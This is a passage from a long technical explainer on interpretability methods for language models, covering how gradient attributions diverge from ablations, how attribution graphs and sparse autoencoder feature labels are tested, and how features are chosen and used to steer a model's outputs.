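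In the experiments, each group of comparable test prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences between their activations covered at most ten independent directions in a space with thousands. For a typical ablation, more than 99% of the change lay outside those ten directions. A larger set of prompts would cover more directions, and the proof doesn't apply to a change that stays entirely within the directions the prompts cover.

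Even then, correlation can mislead. Guo and colleagues give a small example in which two numbers inside a model are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Across prompts, the output rises with the first number at a slope of 1, but changing that number alone doesn't affect the output. SAE features often rise and fall together, so this is probably common.

The gradient avoids the problem because it comes from the model's own computation, not from a record of its behaviour. But it has to be calculated separately for each prompt. Multiplying a feature's average activation by its average gradient ignores any link between the two, and a feature that rarely fires may do so on exactly the prompts where the later layers are most sensitive to it. Depending on the model, the part this shortcut leaves out was larger than the part it keeps in 17–52% of cases, and including it reversed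 the sign of the result in 4–26%.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

A gradient is the slope at one point, while an ablation covers the whole distance from the feature's activation down to zero. If the slope changes on the way, the estimate is off. Suppose that someone lowers feature B in steps and computes the gradient along its direction each time:

| Activation of B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
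|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient along B | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.1 |

The attribution map used only the slope of 0.6 on the left, which gave 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The average slope is 0.35, which gives 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, the effect the ablation measured.

Saturation causes the opposite error, an estimate that is far too low. It often arises in attention, where a softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a model divides its attention between two tokens, and one feature gives the first token a lead of 6 in the scores. The first token then receives 99.75% of the attention. Weakening the feature slightly hardly changes that share, so the gradient is close to zero. An estimate based on that gradient is that removing the feature would lower the share by about 1.5 percentage points, but it would actually fall to 50%. Such a feature can be essential to the answer and still look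 pale on an attribution map, so researchers who ablate only the features with high attributions would never test it.

The estimate also becomes inaccurate for large changes. Guo and colleagues added multiples of a feature's direction to the residual stream and compared the effect with the gradient estimate. When the amount equalled the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4–24% of the features their statistical method had selected. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for 65–74% of them. Removing many features together can also make the estimate inaccurate. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed estimates for two sets of ten features predicted that removing either set would make "Italian" more likely, but both removals made it less likely. For the two features the team tested individually on that prompt,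 the estimates were close to the measured effects.

Integrated gradients, a common repair, replace the single slope with an average over several points between the real activity and a reference point:

$$\text{IG}_i = f_i(x)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_i \cdot \nabla_x m(x_k)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_K$ are the points along the path. For feature B, the five gradients in the table give exactly 0.7. But if every feature needed its own five gradient runs, ablating each one would take less compute. In practice, researchers move the whole input or the whole layer towards the reference point and use the same few gradients for all features. This saves compute, but B is no longer the only feature changing along the path, so the result may not be 0.7 either.

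Even so, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that circuits identified using integrated gradients are more faithful than those identified using the single gradient. Both kinds of circuit overlapped heavily with ones that earlier researchers had found by direct intervention, so a circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

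Other repairs target particular causes. For attention, Templeton and colleagues point to a method called AtP*, which recomputes the softmax where the ordinary estimate would rely on its slope. In the example with two tokens, that step alone would reveal the fall to 50%. Second-order methods take into account how fast the slope itself changes. B's slope changes by 0.25 for each unit of activation, so the correction is ½ × 0.25 × 2² = 0.5, which again brings 1.2 down to 0.7. (The correction is exact here only because the invented slope changes at a constant rate.)

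*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that even effects measured by intervention vary widely across inputs of the same kind. Gradient approximations, including integrated gradients, vary even more, and rewording the prompts can change which circuit is found. It therefore seems wise to use attribution scores to choose which features to ablate, then repeat the whole procedure on paraphrased prompts before trusting the map.

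### When removing a feature changes nothing

Ablation can also miss important features. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this case as an OR gate and distinguishes it from AND gates, which need both inputs, and ADDER gates, in which the contributions add up. It proposes combining two kinds of intervention. The experimenter either damages one component in an intact run or restores one component in a run where the others are damaged. For a pair of features, the results would look like this:

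| How the two features combine | Remove one from an intact run | Restore one when both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| OR | No effect | Full effect |
| AND | Full effect | No effect |
| ADDER | Its own share | Its own share |

Ordinary ablation corresponds to the middle column, so it misses OR gates. It also exaggerates AND gates, because it attributes the whole effect to each of the two features.

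Later layers can also compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Unlike simple redundancy, where the duplicate is active all along, self-repair happens when a later part of the model behaves differently because the feature is gone. For example, an attention component that normally contributes little might start to supply the answer once an earlier component no longer does.

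Some compensation may just be a side effect of how models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each part uses it. If removing a feature shortens the vector, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including the other contributions to the same answer.

Self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for a weakened feature, complicates the comparison between attribution and ablation. The gradient passes through those later parts, so it includes compensation that begins as soon as the feature weakens, but not compensation that begins only when the feature is nearly gone. B's slope falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as B weakens, possibly because a backup gradually takes over. To test this, a researcher could remove B while holding the outputs of the later parts at their original values. If the logit difference then falls by much more than 0.7, the later parts were compensating.

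Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, give an example of redundancy from FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator. When asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, the model still made them red in 62.9% of 240 test images. They multiplied the activation of the main feature for red by −80, a much stronger intervention than setting it to zero, and 43.8% of the images were still red. When they did the same to three more features, which an attribution graph had linked to the first, only 4.2% stayed red. However, some of this drop occurred because the larger intervention destroyed the object in 13.8% of the images.

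Language models show the same pattern. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found that ablating a single feature in Gemma-2-2B rarely changes the answer's logit by much, because several features share one concept. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, and researchers need to ablate features in groups. They can't test every group, since 300 features active at one token already form 44,850 pairs. Attribution graphs are one way to choose which groups to test.

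### Testing whole graphs

An attribution graph gives many more predictions than a one-layer map, because every path through it implies that changing one feature will change another. The graph's numbers are exact for the local replacement model. To test whether they also hold for the original model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effects stayed broadly right, but their size could be badly wrong, and larger dictionaries made this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are the cause.

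Interventions in their case studies usually had the expected effects, but these studies were an easier test. They typically changed several features at once and checked only the direction of the result. They also tried the intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. These checks support a graph's general account, but much of what its numbers predict is unconfirmed.

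Mazur and colleagues tested single features in the image generator, using 86 graphs that each explain one feature. In each graph, they picked the 30 most influential feature nodes, removed them one at a time from the original model, and recorded how the other 29 changed, which gave 870 pairs per graph. They checked whether the pairs with the strongest predicted influence also showed the largest real effects. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. They compare these figures with the average of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model in a similar test. The average was about 0.6 on two other image generators.

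The graphs therefore contain real information about the original model, but individual connections are unreliable. Pairs with about the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their real effect, and the correlation for single graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The test compares only the sizes of effects, so a graph that confused promoting a feature with suppressing it could still get a perfect score. The 86 graphs are also not a random sample, because they come from the team's own case studies.

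Birardi and Paulo instead tested whether groups of features in a graph do what their labels suggest. For each pair of US states, they suppressed the feature groups for one state's city, state or capital, amplified the matching groups for the other, and checked whether Gemma-2-2B named the second state's capital. As a control, they used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. For both the labelled groups and the random features, they tried several combinations and strengths on every pair and counted the best result.

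| Subject | Pairs | Answer switched, labelled groups | Answer switched, matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of label, switched the capital in only 4.2% of pairs. The grouping adds something that influence scores lack, at least for simple factual questions like these.

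In three of the four subjects, however, the random features pushed the original answer down further than the labelled groups did. Almost any large disturbance can make a model less likely to give its usual answer, so if removing a group of features makes the answer disappear, that alone is poor evidence that the group carried it. A random disturbance is much less likely to make the model switch to a particular new answer. Friedman and Song saw a similar difference in Gemma-2-2B. Features selected by their method were better than the most influential features at promoting a new answer, but no better at suppressing the old one.

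Their main experiment shows how a graph can deteriorate when the model changes. They used MEMIT, a method that alters a model's parameters to rewrite one fact, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They drew graphs before and after each edit with the same transcoder, trained on the unedited model. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes through features rather than error nodes. On prompts about the edited fact, this score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Graphs for neighbouring facts hardly changed.

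So a transcoder can go out of date for one fact and keep working for the facts around it, and someone who looked only at completeness could easily miss the damage. Friedman and Song also trained the transcoder further on the edited model's activity, using general text, but this didn't restore the replacement score.

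## Labelling a feature and choosing one to steer

Training an SAE gives each feature a number but no name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody can read example texts for millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. A good label isn't enough to choose which feature to steer, because it normally describes the texts that activate a feature, while steering depends on how the feature affects later layers.

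### How a language model writes and scores a label

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure, which they took from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. For each feature, they collect 29 passages of 21 tokens. Twelve surround the feature's highest activations, seven come from weaker activations, and ten are random. A judge model reads ten of the strongest passages and five of the weaker ones, with brackets around the tokens that activated the feature, and writes a short description of when the feature activates.

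The judge then receives this description and the other 14 passages, shuffled and without brackets. It has to list the passages in which it expects the feature to fire. The label's score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction for passage $m$, and $y_m$ is 1 if the feature's activation exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in the passage.

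These scores are easy to overrate. Ten of the 14 passages are random, and most features are inactive on most random text. A judge that always predicted inactivity would therefore score about 10/14, or 0.71, without using the label, and any score above that depends on only the other four passages.

Labels also vary in how much they predict. Among the examples Wang and colleagues give, one feature has the label "terms related to gravitational lensing and its effects in cosmology" and another has the label "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". It is hard to imagine a steered reply that would refute the second label.

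Random passages are poor at separating labels that are close in meaning. Templeton and colleagues separated such labels by hand for a feature that fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo feature. Because it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, the team settled on "code error". A scoring set of random web text would probably have given "typo in code" and "code error" similar scores, although the two labels predict different results from steering.

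### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Most labels are based on a feature's strongest activations, and they can be wrong about the weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text that activated each of four features matched the feature's label. One of the four was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strong activations matched the label, but it also activated weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and the ratings were lower for weaker activations.

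Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The strength of a feature may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central the text is to the concept. The SAE may have separated the features badly, or features may interfere with one another in the model itself. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activation. The researchers don't worry much about very weak activations, because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

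*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical forum post from 2024, gives more weight to the weak activations. It makes a rough estimate, read by eye from Anthropic's graph, that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". By Anthropic's own rating, a typical text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

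One commenter replied that the strength of each activation should count, and proposed dividing the sum of the activations on bridge texts by the sum of all activations. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 100 times at strength 10 on bridge texts and 900 times at strength 0.5 on other texts. The label fits 10% of the firings but 69% of the total activation. Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who steers by clamping the feature far above its normal maximum doesn't need the weak activations to fit the label. Someone who uses a "code error" feature as an alarm would get many false alarms if it went off at every firing, and would miss some real errors if they raised the threshold.

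Weak activations matter most to the causal test when the experimenter ablates the feature. The same commenter points out that ablating a feature also removes its weak activations, which other computations may use. This could explain changes in the output that the label doesn't predict.

All of this concerns specificity. Sensitivity, or whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues ran only a basic check, giving the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The forum post suggests an even simpler check, searching a large text collection for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature fails to fire.

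### Features that split or go silent

A label also depends on the dictionary that the feature comes from. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in a dictionary with one million features. It split into two more specific features in the dictionary with four million, and into eleven even more specific ones in the dictionary with 34 million. Steering with one of the eleven may bring out only part of the San Francisco concept, and ablating one leaves the other ten in place. Larger dictionaries also add new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features that appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart near San Francisco in the smallest.

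A feature from one dictionary may not appear in another. The *Comments* post compared 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary with the list from the largest, and found counterparts for only seven. A commenter objected that the lists weren't exhaustive and was 80% confident that a proper search would find more.

Splitting can also stop a general feature from firing on some of the texts it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for San Francisco and another for Alcatraz. Since training penalizes every active feature, the SAE may reduce the penalty by using only the Alcatraz feature on texts about the prison, so the San Francisco feature doesn't fire there. Researchers call this absorption. The label "San Francisco" still looks right, because every text in which the feature fires is about the city, but the feature's absence from a heat map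 no longer means that the city is absent from the text. Larger dictionaries have more specific features that could replace a general one in this way. Absorption also depends on the SAE's other settings. Wang and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size and saw more absorption in those that let more features be active at once, most clearly on a Qwen model.

### Features that detect and features that write

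To find features that are good for steering, Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. They score every feature for each role.

Both scores start from a list $L$ of the 20 tokens that the feature seems to promote. To get this list, they take the decoder direction, treat it as if it were the vector after the last layer, and convert it into logits, a shortcut known as the logit lens. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. Let $T$ be the set of these tokens. Then

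$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

is the share of them that are also on the list. A high input score means that the feature fires on the same words that it seems to promote.

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and add ten times the strongest feature activation at that point to the feature they are testing. They find the token from $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

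$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The rank makes little difference to the output score in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term is still 0.996 for a token at rank 1,000. The score is roughly the probability that steering adds to the feature's best token. That token is usually very unlikely after a neutral opening, so one steered run per feature is enough to estimate the score.

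The "primary" feature, which made the model repeat "school", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature that produced fluent sentences about hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 features, 100 from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and most had at least one score near zero. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers, and features in between tended to score low on both.

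Steering with one of the few features that have two high scores often seems to make the model continue as if it had just read the word at the top of the feature's list. The "primary" feature behaved the same way. Steering with a feature that has "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses" over and over, and steering with one that has "missions" at the top produced "statement".

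### What filtering by output score gains

Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. Without a filter, the average count was 0.5 to 0.6. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, it rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Discarding the same number of features at random didn't help. The filter also worked within the later layers, so its benefit doesn't come only from selecting features near the end of the model.

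This test favours the output score, because the same 20 tokens define both the score and success. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates from 0 to 2 how well a steered reply expresses a concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero. Arad and colleagues used it with two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

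| SAE features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench had reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the team's own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. The nearly threefold gain they describe is relative to the published results. Their unfiltered run already scored higher than those results, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge model is inconsistent.

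The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. That is fine if any feature that steers well will do. But if you need to steer one particular concept and its only feature has a low output score, that feature will probably steer poorly, and the filter doesn't supply a better one.

The output score probably undervalues some features too. A feature scores well if it promotes particular words straight after a neutral opening. A feature for a tone of voice or for inner conflict might change a whole reply without making any one of its 20 tokens likely. This may partly explain the low scores in the middle layers, where researchers often look for abstract features.

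### Do well-labelled features steer better?

If input and output roles are largely separate, a label's score should only weakly predict how well the feature steers. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and the set covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. For each SAE, the team averaged the label scores of 100 features and then steered with the same features. They chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions, then scored it on five other instructions as AxBench does.

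SAEs with better label scores steered somewhat better. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with several hundred active features per token.

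That result is about choosing an SAE. Within an SAE, picking the features with the best labels mostly made steering worse. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the top 10% of features by label score, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on the Qwen model.

They propose a different rule, which ignores what the feature promotes and looks only at how much it changes the model's confidence. Let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the most likely next token. In the version that worked best, confidence is measured by

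$$C = -\log p_{\max}, \qquad \Delta C = C_{\text{steered}} - C_{\text{unsteered}}$$

so a lower $C$ means a more confident model. If steering raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $C$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and $\Delta C$ is −1.39. Like the output score, it takes one steered run on a neutral opening, plus an unsteered run that all features can share. Wang and colleagues rank the features by $\Delta C$, try groups from both extremes and keep the group that steers best.

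| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The confidence rule's headline 52.52% improvement over the output score is a difference in percentage points. Compared with using all features, the output score improved steering by 70–80% and the confidence rule by 104–146%, and the gap between the two averages 52.52 points. Calculated directly from the scores in the table, the confidence rule's improvement over the output score is 41%, 37% and 13%.

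The reported scores also partly reflect luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups for each SAE, some with only one to five features per direction, and reported the best. The confidence rule scored higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but in one of the others it scored only 0.143 against 0.389. Even the best average in the table, 0.399, is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

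The large changes in confidence don't seem to come mainly from features garbling the output, since ratings for following the instruction stayed between about 1.5 and 2. But the rule doesn't test whether a feature produces what its label describes.

Among the features chosen by confidence, the correlation between label scores and steering scores fell from 0.298 to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues had reported −0.07 in their October 2025 preprint, where they compared label scores with the gain from selection instead of the final steering score. Both figures suggest that good labels don't help to predict steering, but neither is evidence that they make it worse.

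Labels are still necessary for the causal test. A feature that strongly changes the output but has a vague label can help control a model, but steering it can't test whether the label is right, because there is no specific change in the output to check for.

### Forecasting how hard a feature is to steer

Trying out features takes time, since each may need testing at several strengths and on many prompts. Two studies from 2026 looked for signs that would predict the result.

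Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, relied mainly on the SAE's decoder directions. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which measures how crowded its surroundings are. (They also measured how closely each feature's activations on 99 prompts followed those of other features, but this proved an unreliable guide.) They then looked for the smallest steering strength that made the model refuse at least ten percentage points more of 100 safety-related prompts:

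$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is the share of refusals at strength $\alpha$. They expected crowded features to need less strength. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 3 along the other. If the neighbours promote refusal too, they all help.

| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Correlation of crowding with strength needed | Features that never reached the threshold |
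|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 77% | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 85% | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 48% | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 86% | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 47% | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 72% | −0.22 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 50% | 0.01 | 13% |

The correlations cover only the features that reached the threshold. Crowded features needed less strength in both Gemma models and in Llama, though the correlation was weaker in Llama. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, close to the output, the relationship was no longer significant, and many of the steered replies broke down. On Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict which responsive features needed less strength, and crowded features were, if anything, more likely never to respond. Even where crowding was predictive, it predicted only how the features ranked by the strength they needed, not the strength each would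 need.

The study covers only increases in refusal. Its automatic detector relied on set phrases and missed about 43% of refusals, which Khan and colleagues argue probably weakened the measured correlations.

If they are right that a crowded feature is easy to steer because its neighbours move along with it, the drawback is that the effect doesn't come from that feature alone. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easy-to-steer features pointed towards refusal over three times as strongly as those of hard-to-steer ones, but they didn't measure side effects.

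### Forecasting side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured them for 300 features in each of four models. He added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of many different texts and recorded two things. The stability of a feature is the average of

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\Delta \ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta \ell}\right)\right|$$

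where $\Delta \ell_i$ is the change in all the logits on text $i$ and $\overline{\Delta \ell}$ is the average change. It is close to 1 if steering shifts the logits along the same line in every text. Spillover is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

Duan then predicted both from statistics that can be computed without steering the feature. These include the crowding of its decoder direction, how often and how strongly it fires, which features fire along with it, and how strongly its direction would affect the logits if it went straight to the output. In all four models, a combination of these statistics that excluded firing strength worked better than firing frequency or firing strength alone.

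To test whether this is useful in practice, he used the predictor to rank held-out features, then used fresh texts to compare those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Spillover, clean vs messy | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 | Stability only |
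| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450 | Spillover only, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281 | Spillover only |

So fitting a predictor carried over between models to some extent, but no single statistic did. The most predictive statistic was crowding in GPT-2, the direct effect on the logits in Llama, and the length of the encoder vector in Gemma. In Pythia, a very small research model, it was crowding for predicting stability and the direct effect on the logits for predicting spillover. When Duan used a dictionary four times as large for Llama, the predictions still beat the simple baselines, but their advantage on fresh texts became less consistent and shifted from spillover to stability.

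In GPT-2, more crowded features disturbed more of the later features, with a correlation of 0.47. This result fits the worry that features that are easy to steer are also less precise, but it comes from a different model and task than the refusal experiments.

The low stability in Gemma and Llama may matter more than the differences between groups. At about 0.2, the same push changes the logits in quite different directions from one text to the next, even for features that the predictor rated clean. A result on one prompt is thus weak evidence about what a feature does in general. (These figures concern a small push at a single token. Stronger steering over a whole reply could be more consistent, or less.)

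To fit the predictor for a new model, someone first has to steer a few hundred of its features and measure the results. This is worth the effort for a team that plans to screen thousands of features, but hardly for one that wants to test five.

### A procedure for choosing a feature

The evidence supports roughly the following procedure for someone who wants to use steering to test a label:

1. **Write down the concept and the change you expect in the output.** With a vague label, almost any change can look like a success afterwards.
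2. **Collect several candidates.** If the aim is to explain a particular reply, start from the attribution map. Otherwise, run texts about the concept through the model and see which features fire. Include close neighbours of each candidate, because the dictionary may have split the concept.
3. **Check the labels on new texts.** Use strong and weak activations, texts about the concept in which the feature might be silent, and near misses such as typos in prose for a feature about errors in code. Random text alone makes a label look better than it is.
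4. **Steer each candidate once on a neutral opening.** Look at the tokens it promotes and at the change in confidence. Drop features that do almost nothing, since their failure to steer would reveal little about the label. Keep an abstract feature from a middle layer if it changes the model's confidence, even if its output score is low.
5. **Use crowding only to decide what to try first.** It may suggest which features need less strength, but the pattern fails in some models, and crowded features may have more side effects.
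6. **Choose the strength on one set of prompts and test on another.** Otherwise the test partly measures how well you tuned the strength. Use varied prompts, because the effect of a feature can differ greatly between texts.
7. **Report how many features you dropped and why.** If 60 of 100 features fail the filter and 30 of the rest steer as their labels predict, the success rate is 75% among the features tested but 30% among those with labels.

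## Turning a feature up or down

There are several ways to change the chosen feature, and they differ most when the feature is inactive. This is usually the case, because an SAE can have millions of features but only a few hundred are active at any token.

### Four operations

The simplest operation adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) calls $\alpha$ the steering strength. The push is the same at every token, regardless of how active the feature already was.

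Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value $v$ by adding $(v - f_i(x))\,d_i$. This adds the full $v\,d_i$ if the feature is inactive and only the difference if it is active, so a feature already above $v$ is lowered. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, but Templeton and colleagues sometimes clamped features to negative values, which adds a negative multiple of the direction. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes negative values as suppressing a concept and positive values as encouraging it. But if the feature was inactive, there was nothing to suppress, and a negative clamp moves the model's activations along $-d_i$.

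Rescaling multiplies the activation by a factor $s$:

$$x' = x + (s-1)\, f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by 2 doubles it, multiplying by 0 ablates it, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. An inactive feature stays inactive, since any multiple of zero is zero. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) multiplies the model's own activation vectors instead. For the prompt "Rome is in", it looks for a few vectors to scale that will change the model's answer from "France" to "Italy".

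Projection removes everything that lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

*AbsTopK* describes projecting out $d_i$ at every layer, so that later layers can't add it back. Projection removes more than ablation does, because other features usually point slightly along $d_i$ too, and projection also removes that part of them.

Suppose that $d_i$ has length 1 and that other features contribute 1 unit along it. The operations then push the model along $d_i$ by these amounts:

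| Operation | Feature active at 3 | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Clamp to 10 | +7 | +10 |
| Multiply by 10 | +27 | 0 |
| Set to zero (ablation) | −3 | 0 |
| Project out | −4 | −1 |

It isn't always clear which operation a paper used. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe clamping in the main text as adding the feature's output times a coefficient, which is rescaling. Their appendix says the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, which is adding. One of their experiments makes a model continue "My favorite drink is" with "coffee". Rescaling could do that only if the coffee feature was already slightly active, while adding could do it even if the feature was inactive.

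Steering leaves the model's weights alone, but some changes to the weights have exactly the same effect as steering. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the activity $h$ of a layer's neurons into its output. If someone adds the product $d\,u^\top$ to $W$, then the output becomes

$$(W + d\,u^\top)\,h = Wh + (u \cdot h)\, d$$

which is a push along $d$ with a strength that depends on $h$. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that a much-discussed weight edit works this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had rewritten parts of a small Qwen model, which then did better at maths because it got stuck in loops less often. The edit amounted to steering against a "looping" direction.

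### Choosing the layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They also worried that models spread some features over several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so an SAE trained on it can pick up a feature that those layers built jointly. It may still not fully capture features that later layers help to build.

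Ronge and his colleagues had SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and have little effect in late ones. They didn't measure this systematically.

Part of the pattern may come from the length of the residual stream vectors. In the chat version of the same model, the vector's length is roughly equal to the layer number, so a push of 5 is about as long as the whole vector at layer 5 but only about a sixth as long at layer 30. A fair comparison between layers would scale the push to the vector's length, and late layers might then look less inert. That would fit the finding by Arad and colleagues that features in the last third of the layers often have high output scores.

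### Prompt, answer or both

Templeton and colleagues steered at every token of both the prompt and the reply. This gives the feature the best chance of showing an effect, but the effect could come from steering the prompt, the reply, or both. Steering the prompt changes the vectors that attention passes to later tokens, so the model may misinterpret the question. Steering the reply acts on each new word as it is generated. To separate these causes, a researcher has to steer the prompt and the reply in separate runs.

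Steering the reply also creates feedback. Once the model has written "Golden Gate", those words activate the bridge feature on their own. If the experimenter is also adding a fixed amount to the feature, its activation rises above the intended level. Clamping prevents this by holding the activation at a set value.

The first token needs separate treatment. Ronge and colleagues found features that fire very strongly on the marker that opens every text. One of them, labelled as monetary values and financial information, reaches its maximum of 156 only there. Clamping this feature to 10 at every token would raise it on most words but lower it by 146 on the marker. The marker also distorts any strength stated as a multiple of the feature's maximum, since "twice the maximum" would mean 312, far above the feature's activation on ordinary words. Guo and colleagues avoided such problems in their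 ablations by leaving the first token unchanged.

### The demonstrations of 2024

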